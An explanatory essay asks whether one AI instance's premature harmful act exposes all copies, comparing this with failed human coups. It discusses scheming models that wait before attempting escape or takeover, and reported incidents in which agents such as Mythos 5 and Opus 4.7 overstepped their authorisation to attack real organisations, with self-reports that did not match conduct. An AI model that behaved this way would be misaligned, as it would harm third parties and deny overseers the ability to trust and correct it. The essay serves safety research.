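# Correlated exposure: when one instance of an AI model acts prematurely

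## What is the claim that one copy's early move exposes the rest?

Correlated exposure is the idea that catching one copy of an AI model in a harmful act also exposes the other copies. All the copies run on the same weights, so whatever led the first copy to act may be present in all of them, and the developer can change them all. By contrast, when the police catch a human conspirator who has moved too early against a government, they learn mainly about him. His letters or a confession may lead them to some of his associates, but his arrest does not alter the minds of people who sympathised with him and did nothing.

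How much warning people would get of a dangerous AI depends partly on whether this contrast holds. If one failed attempt could ruin the prospects of all its copies, an AI has a reason to hold back that a lone rebel lacks, and while it holds back nobody sees what it would do later. But a developer who catches an early attempt may gain far more from it than a government gains from one arrest.

### Weights, instances and versions

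A modern AI model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, is essentially a file of numbers, called weights, that govern its response to any input. During training, a computer program repeatedly makes small adjustments to these weights so that the model's output comes closer to what the developer rewards. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the developer loads the same file onto many machines.

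An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own task and its own context. The context is the material it has to work from: its instructions, the conversation so far, documents, and the results of programs it has run. One instance can be working on a tax return while another works on a genetics database, and neither has access to the other's context unless somebody connects them, as developers and customers sometimes do. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character the company wants its models to have, describes one instance directing others as its subordinates, and two instances negotiating with each other on behalf of different people. Instances without such a connection share the model's weights but have no memory in common.

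A model version is one particular set of weights. Further training changes the weights and produces a new version, which may behave much like the old one or quite differently. This complicates the phrase "all the copies". In *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, an online discussion of how alike the first very advanced AI systems will be, one participant expects them to have the same algorithms but different fine-tuning data. (Fine-tuning is extra training that fits a general model to a particular job.) Two systems with different fine-tuning are different versions, however similar their origins, so what one of them does is less direct evidence about the other.

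Even copies of one version, with the same weights, can behave differently. Their contexts differ, and models usually choose their words partly at random, so two instances can diverge even when their contexts are identical. The copies share a disposition, meaning how likely the model is to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. One bad act shows that this likelihood is above zero, but not how high it is. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on "scheming" (a model deliberately working against its developers while hiding that it does so), similarly argues that anecdotes can draw attention to a risk, but that researchers have to test whether a behaviour repeats, and how often, to establish it.

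A model is misaligned if it is disposed to act against what its developers or users intend. It need not be malicious or conscious. Anthropic acknowledges that a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values after training, possibly without being aware of it, and wants people to be able to correct such faults before they "proliferate or have a negative impact on the world". The company also wants its models to be cautious about acting on their own judgement, partly because they operate at scale, where errors can "compound or be duplicated across conversations".

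Misalignment covers very different cases. One model may ignore a restriction because it prevents the model from finishing a task. Another may, unlike the first, resemble a conspirator, wanting resources or freedom from oversight for something it intends to do months later.

### The lesson from failed plots

Plotters have often moved too early and failed. Some overestimated their support, some feared discovery, and some lost patience. After such an attempt, a government that had suspected little knew it had enemies.

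People infer from this that a misaligned AI might also fail early and visibly. It would make a premature move, meaning a harmful or power-seeking act that people notice and that the AI attempts before it has a good chance of success. The failure would serve as a warning shot, a failed or limited harmful act that alerts people to a larger danger, while the systems were still weak enough to stop.

A participant in *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* gives a reason to doubt this by separating three skills: taking over, deceiving people, and knowing whether one is currently able to take over. If an AI became good at deceiving people and judging its own chances before it became good at taking over, it would wait until an attempt was likely to work, so the first attempt people saw would probably succeed. This requires the skills to arrive in that order, but it doesn't require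 a sudden jump in ability.

Another participant replies that a warning could come from something less than a takeover attempt. Humans deceive one another over smaller things than world domination, so the participant expects AI systems to do the same unless their abilities jump suddenly.

The argument from the three skills depends on the AI having good judgement. Correlated exposure is a separate objection to the historical lesson, based on what the AI stands to lose. If one copy's failure could spoil the chances of all the others, even an AI with no better judgement than a human rebel might have reason to be more careful than he was.

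### The claim as a chain of six steps

*Catching AIs red-handed* sets out the core of the argument. It was published by Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to use AI models safely even if they are working against their developers. It deals with models that try to "escape", a shorthand for several kinds of harm that would be hard to reverse, such as a model copying its own weights out of the developer's control. It claims that once a developer has caught such a model even a few times, the model is less likely ever to succeed. Safety researchers often point out that developers may not survive a single failure of their safeguards at a bad moment. Redwood Research adds that the model also risks a great deal on each attempt, so both sides "desperately want to succeed on the 'first critical try'".

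Redwood Research focuses mostly on what developers should do before and after catching an AI. The claim needs more steps of argument to predict when an AI would act.

1. One instance acts, and people notice. An attempt can also fail without anyone noticing. Redwood Research mentions attempts that need several instances and die out because a later one does not carry on, and actions that a safeguard blocks without bringing them to a person's attention. The developer then learns nothing, and the other copies go on as before.

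2. The act is evidence about all the instances. The weights that produced it are running everywhere else, so they could produce it again. How likely that is depends on what set it off. Perhaps the instance was following a garbled instruction that no other copy will ever receive, in which case its act is weak evidence about the rest. Redwood Research sets a high bar here. To catch a model, in its sense, a developer must find inputs on which the model takes catastrophic actions far more often than it would if it were not looking for chances to do so. That is a finding about the model, and one instance's strange behaviour may fall well short of it.

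3. The developer responds across all of them. The response, or fix, might be retraining, closer monitoring, tighter isolation from other computer systems, or withdrawal of the model. In 2026 OpenAI paused internal deployment to build new safeguards, a decision that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, welcomed. But a developer may also put the act down to a bug, repair one product and carry on. Redwood Research expects many people to oppose a shutdown when the moment comes, including customers whose contracts penalise interruptions, and it plans for the possibility that a developer knowingly keeps a scheming model in use.

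4. The response reduces the other instances' later chances. It might not. A fix may block the kind of attempt that the developer saw and leave the disposition behind it untouched. Redwood Research warns against fitting defences too closely to the attempts already on record, and adds that a scheming model might make poor attempts on purpose, so that the developer strengthens the wrong safeguards.

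5. The AI foresees this and cares about it. Foreseeing it takes some knowledge of its own situation: that it is one copy among many, that people are watching, and that they change models which misbehave. An older essay, Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures*, imagines a model with this kind of knowledge and argues that it would have reason to appear safe for as long as humans were in control. Caring is a further condition. A model that breaks a rule in order to finish this afternoon's task has no stake in what happens to other copies next month. Nor does an instance whose preferences are indexical, which means that they concern what happens to this instance and not to others like it. As a participant in *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* remarks, even identical systems could have preferences of that sort and come into conflict over them.

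6. So it waits longer than a human plotter would. This follows only if the extra loss from exposure outweighs the reasons for hurry. Developers replace their models, and a model that waits may find that a successor with other aims has taken its place, or that a rival system has moved first. The comparison with the human is not all in one direction either. A failed rebel may lose his life, while an instance stops running when its task ends whether it has rebelled or not.

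Each step can fail, and the following sections test them. The last two are especially doubtful because they assume the model predicts consequences and chooses based on them. That description may fit some models in some situations but be quite wrong for others.

### Shared exposure and deterrence

Whether discovering one copy's act exposes the others is a separate question from whether an AI would hold back for that reason.

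Whether one copy's early move exposes the rest depends on how far the copies share the disposition behind it, whether the developer changes all of them, and whether the changes work. This can happen whether or not the AI expects it. Whether the risk of exposure deters an AI depends on what the AI expects and wants, since it can respond only to exposure that it expects. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* similarly describes a rational takeover attempt from the AI's own perspective. The attempt must have a realistic chance of success from that perspective, which the essay assumes is reasonably accurate.

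A model can underestimate or overestimate how severely its developer would react to one bad act. It might expect the developer to overlook the act, go ahead, and cause every copy to be withdrawn. It might also hold back under a developer who would have done nothing, because it absorbed from its training text the idea that developers react severely.

If exposure spreads and the AI is unaware of it or indifferent to it, developers are fortunate, because early failures keep happening and each one gives them a chance to correct every copy. If exposure spreads and the AI takes account of it, developers see fewer early failures, and a long quiet period becomes hard to interpret because the model might be well aligned or might be waiting. If exposure does not spread and nothing deters the AI, the situation is most like the human one, with a series of separate failures that the authorities may or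 may not connect.

If an instance oversteps its limits and the developer retrains the whole model as a result, the incident supports the view that exposure spreads. It may also count against the view that exposure deters, since the prospect of exposure did not prevent the act. Perhaps the model never considered that prospect, had no aim that retraining would damage, or judged the risk worth taking. The incident is evidence against deterrence only if the model weighed the risk and went ahead. A model that never considered the risk is poor evidence about how a more far-sighted one would behave.

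## How far did failed human plots expose people who had not acted?

Governments that caught a few plotters have often gone on to arrest, dismiss or kill many times that number, including people who knew nothing of the plot. The usual contrast with AI is therefore too simple on the human side. The two cases differ in how exposure spreads to those who had not acted, and in what the authorities can then do to them.

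Failed plots often exposed people the plotters knew. Prisoners confessed and gave names. Police seized letters and lists, and looked up who had served with a plotter or married into his family. Someone whom no plotter had met, written to or mentioned was fairly safe from these methods, but could still suffer if suspicion fell on a whole group. After a handful of English Catholics tried to blow up Parliament in 1605, new laws barred Catholics in general from practising law or medicine.

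### The plot of 20 July 1944

On 20 July 1944 Claus von Stauffenberg, a German staff officer, left a bomb in a conference room at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia. The bomb killed four people but only slightly injured Hitler, and the plotters' planned military takeover collapsed within about five hours.

The regime arrested about 7,000 people. A commonly cited total is 4,980 people executed, around 200 of them conspirators. That is more than twenty others for each conspirator, but the regime was executing people for many reasons by then, and it is hard to say how many of the others died because of the bomb.

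Much of the investigation followed links from one person to another. On the afternoon of the attempt, the plotters had sent teleprinter messages to the military districts naming the officers and politicians they were counting on, which gave the Gestapo (the secret police) a list. Carl Goerdeler, whom they wanted as chancellor, named a great many people under interrogation. In September, investigators opened a safe at Zossen, south of Berlin, and found papers on plans to overthrow Hitler that went back to 1938. The papers incriminated men who were already in prison when the bomb went off, including the theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer, whom the SS hanged in April 1945.

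A person could be executed for failing to report the plot. Hans Georg Klamroth, a businessman and reserve major who belonged to both the Nazi party and the SS, learned of the plans from relatives, including his son-in-law. The People's Court sentenced him to death for keeping this to himself, and the regime hanged him five weeks after the bomb.

The regime also punished relatives, under a practice called *Sippenhaft*, or kin liability. It imprisoned wives, parents and siblings, and put dozens of the plotters' children in a home, many of them under new surnames. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, told party leaders that August that treason was in a family's blood. This claim about a shared disposition is probably the closest any of the human cases comes to the argument about shared weights. Heredity doesn't work like that, but kin liability could still frighten other officers, whether or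 not a plotter's wife agreed with him.

The police also suspected people because of the parties they had belonged to. In late August they rounded up some 5,000 former politicians and officials of parties that the Nazis had suppressed in 1933. Few of them had anything to do with the bomb, and the police released many within weeks.

The investigation was broad, but it missed people who had gone much further than Klamroth. Rudolf-Christoph von Gersdorff had tried to kill Hitler in March 1943 with explosives hidden in his coat. Axel von dem Bussche had volunteered for a similar attack that autumn. Bussche went undetected even though he came from Infantry Regiment 9 in Potsdam, which supplied more of the plotters than any other regiment. Both men survived the war, largely because friends who knew what they had done did not name them.

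### Turkey after July 2016

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish armed forces tried to seize power and failed by the next day. The army later said that 8,651 soldiers, about 1.5 per cent of its strength, took part. The government has since suspended or dismissed over 160,000 judges, teachers, police officers and civil servants, more than eighteen times the number of soldiers involved. Between 2016 and 2019 it detained some 511,000 people as alleged followers of Fethullah Gülen, the cleric it blamed for the coup attempt, and it shut at least 131 media outlets. About three million people stood trial for terrorism between 2016 and 2024, but that figure is a poor measure of how many people the coup attempt exposed, because the government had by then extended the purge to supporters of opposition parties.

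Confessions by captured soldiers could explain only a small part of this. Prosecutors mostly looked for signs that somebody belonged to Gülen's movement, such as an account at a particular bank or use of the messaging app ByLock. In December 2017 they conceded that 11,480 phone users had been wrongly listed as ByLock users because other software had redirected their phones to ByLock's servers. Even a correct listing was weak evidence that a schoolteacher would have supported a coup, and weaker evidence that she had known about one.

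The timing also suggests that the failed coup did little to reveal who these people were. The authorities suspended 2,745 judges on 16 July, before anyone could have investigated them, so officials presumably had the names already. Any count of the people who suffered after a failed plot mixes those the plot exposed with those it only gave the government an occasion to punish, and so overstates how much the government learned.

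Some failed coups hardly spread beyond the people who started them. In December 2025 about a dozen soldiers in Benin captured the national television station and took the country's two most senior army officers hostage, before forces from neighbouring countries intervened. According to Modern Ghana's *Benin's failed coup*, anyone who had been waiting to see which side would win then concluded that it would be the government. An early count, which may have grown, put arrests at 14, with a few plotters still at large. But an officer who would have joined on the second day had done nothing by the time the coup collapsed, so an investigator would have had little to find.

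### What rulers usually did after a failed coup

Germany and Turkey are extreme cases. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists 457 coup attempts in 94 states. Of these, 227 (49.7 per cent) succeeded, meaning that the perpetrators seized power and held it for at least seven days. The proportion has barely changed since. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation on leaders who take or keep power unconstitutionally, gives 245 successes in 491 attempts up to 2024. Powell and Thyne still update their data, most recently for an attempt in Niger in August 2026, and have announced substantial revisions.

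A success rate of one half overstates how often conspiracies succeed, because Powell and Thyne count only overt attempts by people inside the state. They leave out plots that police broke up beforehand, partly because newspapers often miss them and partly because governments invent plots to justify repression. In October 2000, for example, Haiti's government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot, and it is unclear whether they would have acted. Powell and Thyne rejected roughly 810 alleged coups from earlier lists, of which 167 involved no overt move against the ruler. Some of those 167 were real conspiracies that failed early, but nobody knows how many.

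Easton and Siverson (2018), in *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d'état*, scored how severe the punishment was after each failed coup and analysed how long the surviving leader then stayed in office. In authoritarian states, harsher purges went with longer tenure. Democratic leaders gained no advantage from purging, and changes in military spending did not lengthen anyone's tenure. Easton and Siverson explain that a purge removes known and potential rivals and deters future ones. The potential rivals had not acted, so if this explanation is right, one group's failure harmed the prospects of others.

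A leader strong enough to carry out a harsh purge might have lasted longer anyway, so the result does not establish that purges prolong a dictator's rule. Also, not every purge that follows a coup attempt happens because of it. *Purging Militaries*, which introduces a dataset of 1,007 military purges under 566 authoritarian leaders between 1965 and 2005, puts the average chance of a purge at about one in four per country per year in most regions. Easton and Siverson's data cover only periods after failed coups, so they cannot be used to compare those purges with routine ones.

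*The Morning After* (Bokobza, Krishnarajan and colleagues, 2022) followed more than 23,000 cabinet members in 115 autocracies from 1967 to 2016 and found that failed coups led to more dismissals, especially of high-ranking ministers and those in strategic posts. One later reproduction had mixed results. Senior ministers may have been dismissed more because they were more often involved in the plots. But the pattern also fits a ruler who cannot tell which ministers are disloyal and so removes those who could do him most harm.

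Muammar Gaddafi survived several coup attempts in Libya. After members of his ruling council tried to overthrow him in 1975, he purged it, cut it from twelve members to five, and began filling sensitive security posts with men from his own tribe. An air force unit rebelled at Tobruk in 1980. Another attempt followed in 1993, this time involving members of a tribe that had been allied with him. Each failed attempt exposed some people who had turned against him, but evidently not those who would do so next. His purges and new guard units still made a coup harder to carry out, and he held power until 2011.

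Dictators who survived a coup attempt commonly took more personal control, since they could choose who commanded the troops even if they could not make their officers loyal. Political scientists score dictators from 0 to 1 on their personal control over the security forces, the ruling party and appointments. The score rises by about 0.06 on average in a year when a dictator survives a coup attempt, compared with 0.009 in a year without one.

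### Sympathisers whom no purge reached

Rulers could not look into a sympathiser's mind. In 1606 the English Parliament tried to test Catholics' loyalty by requiring them to swear an oath denying that the pope could depose the king, but a Catholic who was willing to lie could pass. Rulers also could not directly change the mind of someone they knew to be hostile. They could kill, imprison or frighten him, or try to win him over, but they had to find him first.

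Movements could therefore outlast very bad failures. On 26 July 1953 Fidel Castro led about 160 people in an attack on the Moncada barracks in Santiago de Cuba. The attack failed within hours, and soldiers killed dozens of captured attackers. Fulgencio Batista's government put opposition politicians on trial alongside the survivors, but the judges acquitted the politicians. Castro received a fifteen-year sentence, but Batista released him under an amnesty in 1955. In December 1956 Castro returned from Mexico by boat with 81 companions, of whom only about twenty regrouped in the mountains.

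By the time of his landing, Castro had help from people the 1953 investigation had not touched. Frank País, who took no part in the Moncada attack, organised a rising in Santiago to coincide with the landing and built up the movement's urban network. The failed attack had brought the movement recruits as well as arrests, and the movement took its name from the date, 26 July. Batista fled on 1 January 1959.

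The Russian revolutionaries faced a far more capable police force. In December 1905 the tsar's government arrested the leaders of the St Petersburg soviet, a council of workers' delegates, and crushed an armed rising in Moscow. Field courts-martial executed more than a thousand people in 1906 and 1907. The secret police later had an informer, Roman Malinovsky, on the Bolshevik party's central committee, so the government knew a good deal about the Bolsheviks. But the revolution of February 1917 began with strikes and bread protests and succeeded when soldiers of the capital's garrison mutinied. Few of those soldiers can have been in police files.

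The Bolsheviks failed again in July 1917, when their supporters joined armed demonstrations in the capital that the new Provisional Government put down. The government arrested Leon Trotsky, a leader of the 1905 soviet, and Lenin fled to Finland. The Bolsheviks still took power less than four months later.

People remember these cases because the movements eventually won, which makes them a biased sample. The German plotters got no second attempt, and nobody has a full list of the movements that dissolved after one failure. Batista's amnesty also helped Castro a great deal. The cases show that exposure left many sympathisers free to act later, but we can't tell from them how often sympathisers managed to do so.

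### Tirole's model of collective reputation

*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996), by the economist Jean Tirole, gives a formal model of how some members' conduct can harm the rest of the group. Tirole treated a group's reputation as the sum of its members' reputations and examined how it affects people who have done nothing wrong. He had set out the mathematics in a 1993 working paper of the same title, with corruption as the main example.

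In each period an employer meets a worker and offers him either a job that requires trust or a safer, less productive one. Some workers never cheat, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists who cheat when they benefit from it. If a worker has cheated before, the employer finds out with probability *x*, so a clean record may belong to an honest worker or to a cheat she failed to detect. To judge which is more likely, she has to consider how people in his group generally behave.

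Some made-up numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that 40 per cent of workers are honest, 10 per cent always cheat and 50 per cent are opportunists. One worker in five is new each period, *x* is one half, and the employer offers the trusted job only to someone who is at least two-thirds likely to behave. Of the workers who cheat whenever they can, 60 per cent will look clean to her: the new fifth, who have no past, and half of the others. If the opportunists are behaving honestly, a worker with a clean record will behave with probability

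0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.94,

and she trusts him. If the opportunists are cheating, the probability is

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6) ≈ 0.53,

and she doesn't, although his own record is the same in both cases.

Either situation can sustain itself. Where employers trust people with clean records, an opportunist stays honest as long as *G* < *δx*(*B* − *b*), where *G* is what he gains by cheating once, *B* − *b* is what he loses in a period when an employer distrusts him, and *δ* is the weight he gives to the next period. Where employers trust nobody, he cheats because he has no reputation to protect.

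The result depends on the employer's poor information. If she always discovered past cheating, the only cheats with clean records would be new workers. The 0.53 would rise to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2), or about 0.77, and she would again trust a worker with a clean record. Tirole concludes that collective reputation would play no role if everyone could observe individual behaviour perfectly.

He also shows that suspicion can persist after the people who caused it have left. Suppose a brief temptation leads every current worker to cheat, which damages their records, and they go on cheating. New workers arrive with clean records, but an employer cannot tell that they are new, so she distrusts them too. If they expect this to last long enough, honesty isn't worth their while, and employers come to distrust the next arrivals as well. A short crackdown on corruption does not break this cycle.

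Tirole's model fairly describes a group purge if the employer is a ruler and the trusted job is command of a tank brigade. A coup attempt by officers from one region makes the ruler trust every officer from that region less, so he moves them all to desk jobs. An officer he will distrust regardless then has less reason to stay loyal, so the purge may create some of the disloyalty the ruler fears. The model fits less well in that Tirole's employer judges people by the average conduct of their whole group, whereas rulers have condemned large groups for what a few dozen members did.

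### Links, group suspicion and identical weights

When human plots failed, exposure spread through links between people and through suspicion of the groups they belonged to. Many underground movements organised themselves in small cells to protect members by keeping them ignorant of one another. Keeping copies of an AI model ignorant of one another does not protect them, because exposure spreads through their identical weights, which the developer already has.

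An isolated instance, however, has no accomplices to name under questioning. When instances work together, their messages can incriminate them, much as letters incriminated the German plotters. Exposure then spreads through their communication as well as their shared weights.

Rulers suspected whole groups because they knew too little about the individuals in them. Officers of the same regiment had different minds, so their regiment was only a rough guide to what each of them thought. Tirole's kind of reasoning fits AI models best when their weights also differ, for instance when an earlier model's actions make a developer suspicious of a successor or of another company's model with similar training.

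The remedies differ even more. A ruler had to find each sympathiser before he could remove or intimidate him. A developer can replace the weights behind every copy it runs, including copies that have done nothing and that it would never have noticed, though the new weights may still have the old disposition. The human cases have no equivalent to that reach. But a rebel who moved early also put others at risk. If he cared about his family or his cause, he stood to lose more than his own life, and an AI's loss has to be compared with that larger loss.

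## How much does one instance's act reveal about the other instances?

Instances with identical weights can behave differently because of context and chance, so a developer that catches one in a harmful act needs to know how often instances in a given situation would act that way.

### Nine runs out of 43

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity exercise in which AI agents (models that work through many steps on their own) had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI had given them internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block help with cyberattacks. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual traffic and discovered that some agents had been acting against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19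 such actions in 10 of the 122 runs.

The worst act came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

AISI did 43 runs of Mythos 5, and 17 of the 19 actions came from nine, or about one in five, of those runs. The other two actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI ran 35 times. In 34 other runs, the same weights that produced the attack produced nothing that AISI counted as out of bounds.

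The nine runs were not independent, however. Most of the actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent. An agent also left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve by permitted means, although agents sometimes overstepped even with correct instructions. OpenAI points out that AISI had not told the agents explicitly how they could use the internet. The one-in-five figure describes that exercise fairly, but it is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would do such things while fixing a customer's website.

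### Anthropic's four incidents

That same month, after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its models, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. In August Anthropic found a seventh that the search had missed. All seven took place in hacking exercises with fictional targets. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

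In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attempted the same exercise. All four instances failed to get what they needed from the fictional company, found a real company with nearly the same name, and attacked it. All four eventually recognised that the company was real, but none stopped for that reason.

The other three incidents were single runs of different models. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model lost access to its target, searched for it, and broke into an unrelated company's system, but stopped after recognising the company's name. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried eight times to give up, but a fault kept the exercise running, and the model broke into a third party's machine.

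The Opus 4.7 runs suggest that instances with identical weights and the same task can repeatedly make the same mistake. But calculating a rate from the four matching mistakes would require knowing how many instances met the same difficulty and left the company alone. One instance also came across traces that other instances had probably left in the company's system, and seems to have mistaken one for part of the exercise.

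Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate is not very informative either. The useful rate would cover only instances given an exercise that mixes signs of simulation with signs of reality and has no permitted solution. Anthropic says it had never deliberately tested such an exercise, so probably few of the 141,006 runs included one.

### Running the same model again

Investigators can estimate how often a model would repeat an act by resampling. They take the record of the incident, cut it off at a chosen point, run the model from there many times, and count how often it does the same thing. They can also alter a fact in the record and see whether the count changes. Nobody could do this with a person, for example to find out how often Stauffenberg would have left the bomb in the conference room.

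Suppose that investigators start with no view about the rate and treat every value from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely (a uniform prior). If the model acts *k* times in *n* reruns, their best estimate of the rate is

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

If the model acts in 60 of 100 reruns, the estimated rate is 61/102, or about 60 per cent, and if it acts in none, the estimate is 1/102, or about 1 per cent. The second estimate is above zero because a true rate of 2 or 3 per cent would still be quite possible after 100 reruns without an act. Even at 1 per cent, a developer with 10,000 instances in that situation should expect about 100 of them to act.

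With one run and one act, the formula gives two-thirds. That estimate is far too high for most incidents, since the developer is looking at the run only because something went wrong in it.

A single run can also make a model look safer than it is. In July Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better, because the internal research model, the most recent of the three it had then examined, had stopped by itself. Anthropic later reran the model from the point where it had recognised the company, for up to ten actions each time, and it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of reruns. Most copies in the original instance's place would therefore have continued, at least for a while.

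It is uncertain how long the instances would have continued the attack. If a model has an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every ten actions, about four in five instances will have stopped after 300 actions. But if something in the context keeps the model going, the same thing will probably keep it going next time, and the attack could continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

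The same uncertainty affects what one act reveals about other instances. A rate of 5 per cent might mean that every instance has a one-in-twenty chance of acting, or that one context in twenty triggers the act every time. Investigators cannot distinguish these by rerunning a single incident, however many times they rerun it, and would have to start from many different points.

Investigators can at least learn which facts in a context matter by changing them and rerunning the model. The internal model never stopped when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, and always stopped when Anthropic began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. Opus 4.7 responded more to limits on its authorisation than to evidence that the company was real. It acted against the real company in about 69 per cent of unaltered reruns and 67 per cent of those with added evidence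 that the business was genuine. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut this to 23 per cent, mostly harmless reading of pages and data, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. The incident therefore gives much less reason to suspect an instance of Opus 4.7 with clear limits on its authority than one without them.

Mythos 5 was harder to stop. Anthropic reran it from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package. When given more evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before. Telling it flatly that it was on the public internet did stop the original plan. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90 per cent of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40 per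 cent if it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model has a kind of momentum and continues largely because it has already been continuing.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes similar work on the AISI incident. On a long task, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary and continues from that. The investigators took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and made as many as 16 edits to indicate that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue, using a simulator to supply the results of its actions so that nothing reached the real internet.

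With all 16 edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 reruns, counting preparation for a further attack as continuing. When the summary also contained a section with an instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. With a uniform prior, those results give estimated rates of 96 and 15 per cent. The explicit prohibition didn't always work, but it made far more difference than 16 pieces of information from which the model could have inferred the same thing.

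In the original exercise, Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of 43 runs, compared with the 25 out of 25. Chance seems to have mattered little once an instance was about to submit the code. The nine runs probably diverged from the other 34 earlier, in what each instance found or tried first. If so, many of the instances that behaved well would have behaved badly had they reached the same point.

Each rerun begins with a record in which the model has already done several harmful things. This weakens that inference, because the reruns measure the model's readiness to continue an attack, which may be much greater than its readiness to start one.

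### Answers that did not match conduct

Investigators can also question a model. They copy the record up to a chosen point, add a question, and read the model's reply. Because the original record stays unchanged, they can repeat this with different wording as often as they like.

Mythos 5's answers were a poor guide to its conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues asked it whether continuing would harm a real person and whether doing so was within the scope of the exercise. After about four edits to the summary, the model answered correctly more often than not, but its rate of attack did not fall.

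Anthropic asked the internal research model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 replies, but in 210 of those it then continued the task, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. Mythos 5 admitted possible real-world harm in 13 per cent of replies, and in 27 per cent when Anthropic told it that the operators would not read its answer.

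Separate instances of Mythos 5 also judged the same evidence very differently from the instance in the incident. When Anthropic showed them the results of that instance's actions one at a time, without the rest of the record, they took 79 per cent of the results as signs of a real system. The original instance had clearly done so for about 1 per cent. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model reads evidence in whatever way lets it continue. So a developer that asks a fresh instance whether an act would be wrong may get a good answer but learn little about what an instance well into a task will do.

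Anthropic made a related mistake in its first account, in July, when it relied on the models' written reasoning to report that they had believed they were in a simulation. It has since said that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. It still trusts written reasoning and models' answers to questions more than resampling, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That may be sensible for explaining why a model acted, but resampling seems to be better evidence of what other instances will do, since it measures behavior directly.

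### Misalignment that spreads between instances

All of this assumes that the disposition is in the weights, so every instance has it from the start. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes how a model might instead behave well in every test before release, then meet an unusual task in use that leads one instance to adopt a harmful aim. The aim could then reach other instances through shared code, memory files or the internet. An instance with a long-term goal would have a reason to spread it, because more instances would then be working towards it.

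Redwood Research gives the example of xAI's Grok, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X, though that episode involved no plan. Redwood Research thought the models of the time were quite unlikely to spread a trait deliberately, because they were too unreliable, too poor at long-term planning and too easy to notice. It expects those obstacles to weaken, and considers such spreading the most plausible way for a model to become consistently hostile to its developers in the near future.

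If misalignment spreads like this, an act by one instance will mainly implicate others that have read the same material, rather than every instance of that version. Links between instances would matter again, as they did for human plotters. Rerunning the model from a clean start might reveal nothing wrong. A better test would be to rerun the incident without the shared notes, then give the notes to a fresh instance and see whether it acts the same way.

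In the AISI incident, later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left, which was a mild form of contact between instances. But the later agents were also solving the same exercise, so it is unclear whether they picked up a willingness to overstep or just a convenient way to do it.

### From one model to other models

An incident may also be evidence about models with different weights. In an essay on how alike the first very advanced AI systems will be, Evan Hubinger argued that AIs deployed together will probably all be aligned, or all misaligned, to about the same degree.

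The argument rests mostly on cost. Training an advanced model costs far more than running it, so its developer will run many copies and adapt them to different jobs instead of training a new model for each. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy access than to compete. Those that do compete will copy a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers will also use existing models to help build their successors, and the successors will tend to inherit whatever alignment those models have. Hubinger concluded that an early warning was unlikely, since misaligned systems with similar aims could wait and then act together.

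The main objection in the comments was that similar algorithms do not imply similar alignment, which a critic expected to depend heavily on fine-tuning. Hubinger replied that once a model is general enough, fine-tuning mostly teaches it which task to do rather than changing its underlying aims. Some evidence now favours the critic. Anthropic compared the released Mythos 5 with a version that branched off midway through training and then received more exercises that rewarded respecting limits. On a scale from 1 to 10 (worst), the released model averaged about 4.1 for biased reasoning and the other version about 2.8. The comparison used only 12 scenarios and measured a bad reasoning habit, which may be easier to change than a long-term aim.

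Other commenters asked why a competitor wouldn't skimp on alignment, and why models that ended up with wrong goals should have the same wrong goals. Hubinger answered that copying an existing alignment method would be easiest, and that wrong goals would reflect the biases of the training process, which would be much the same each time. One participant supported Hubinger by noting that rival air forces in any one period have flown very similar fighter aircraft. Another pointed out that the Manhattan Project developed two quite different bombs at once, and both worked.

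The critic also thought people would correct faults as they found them, so later systems should differ from earlier ones. Hubinger expected many organisations to keep copying methods with known safety problems.

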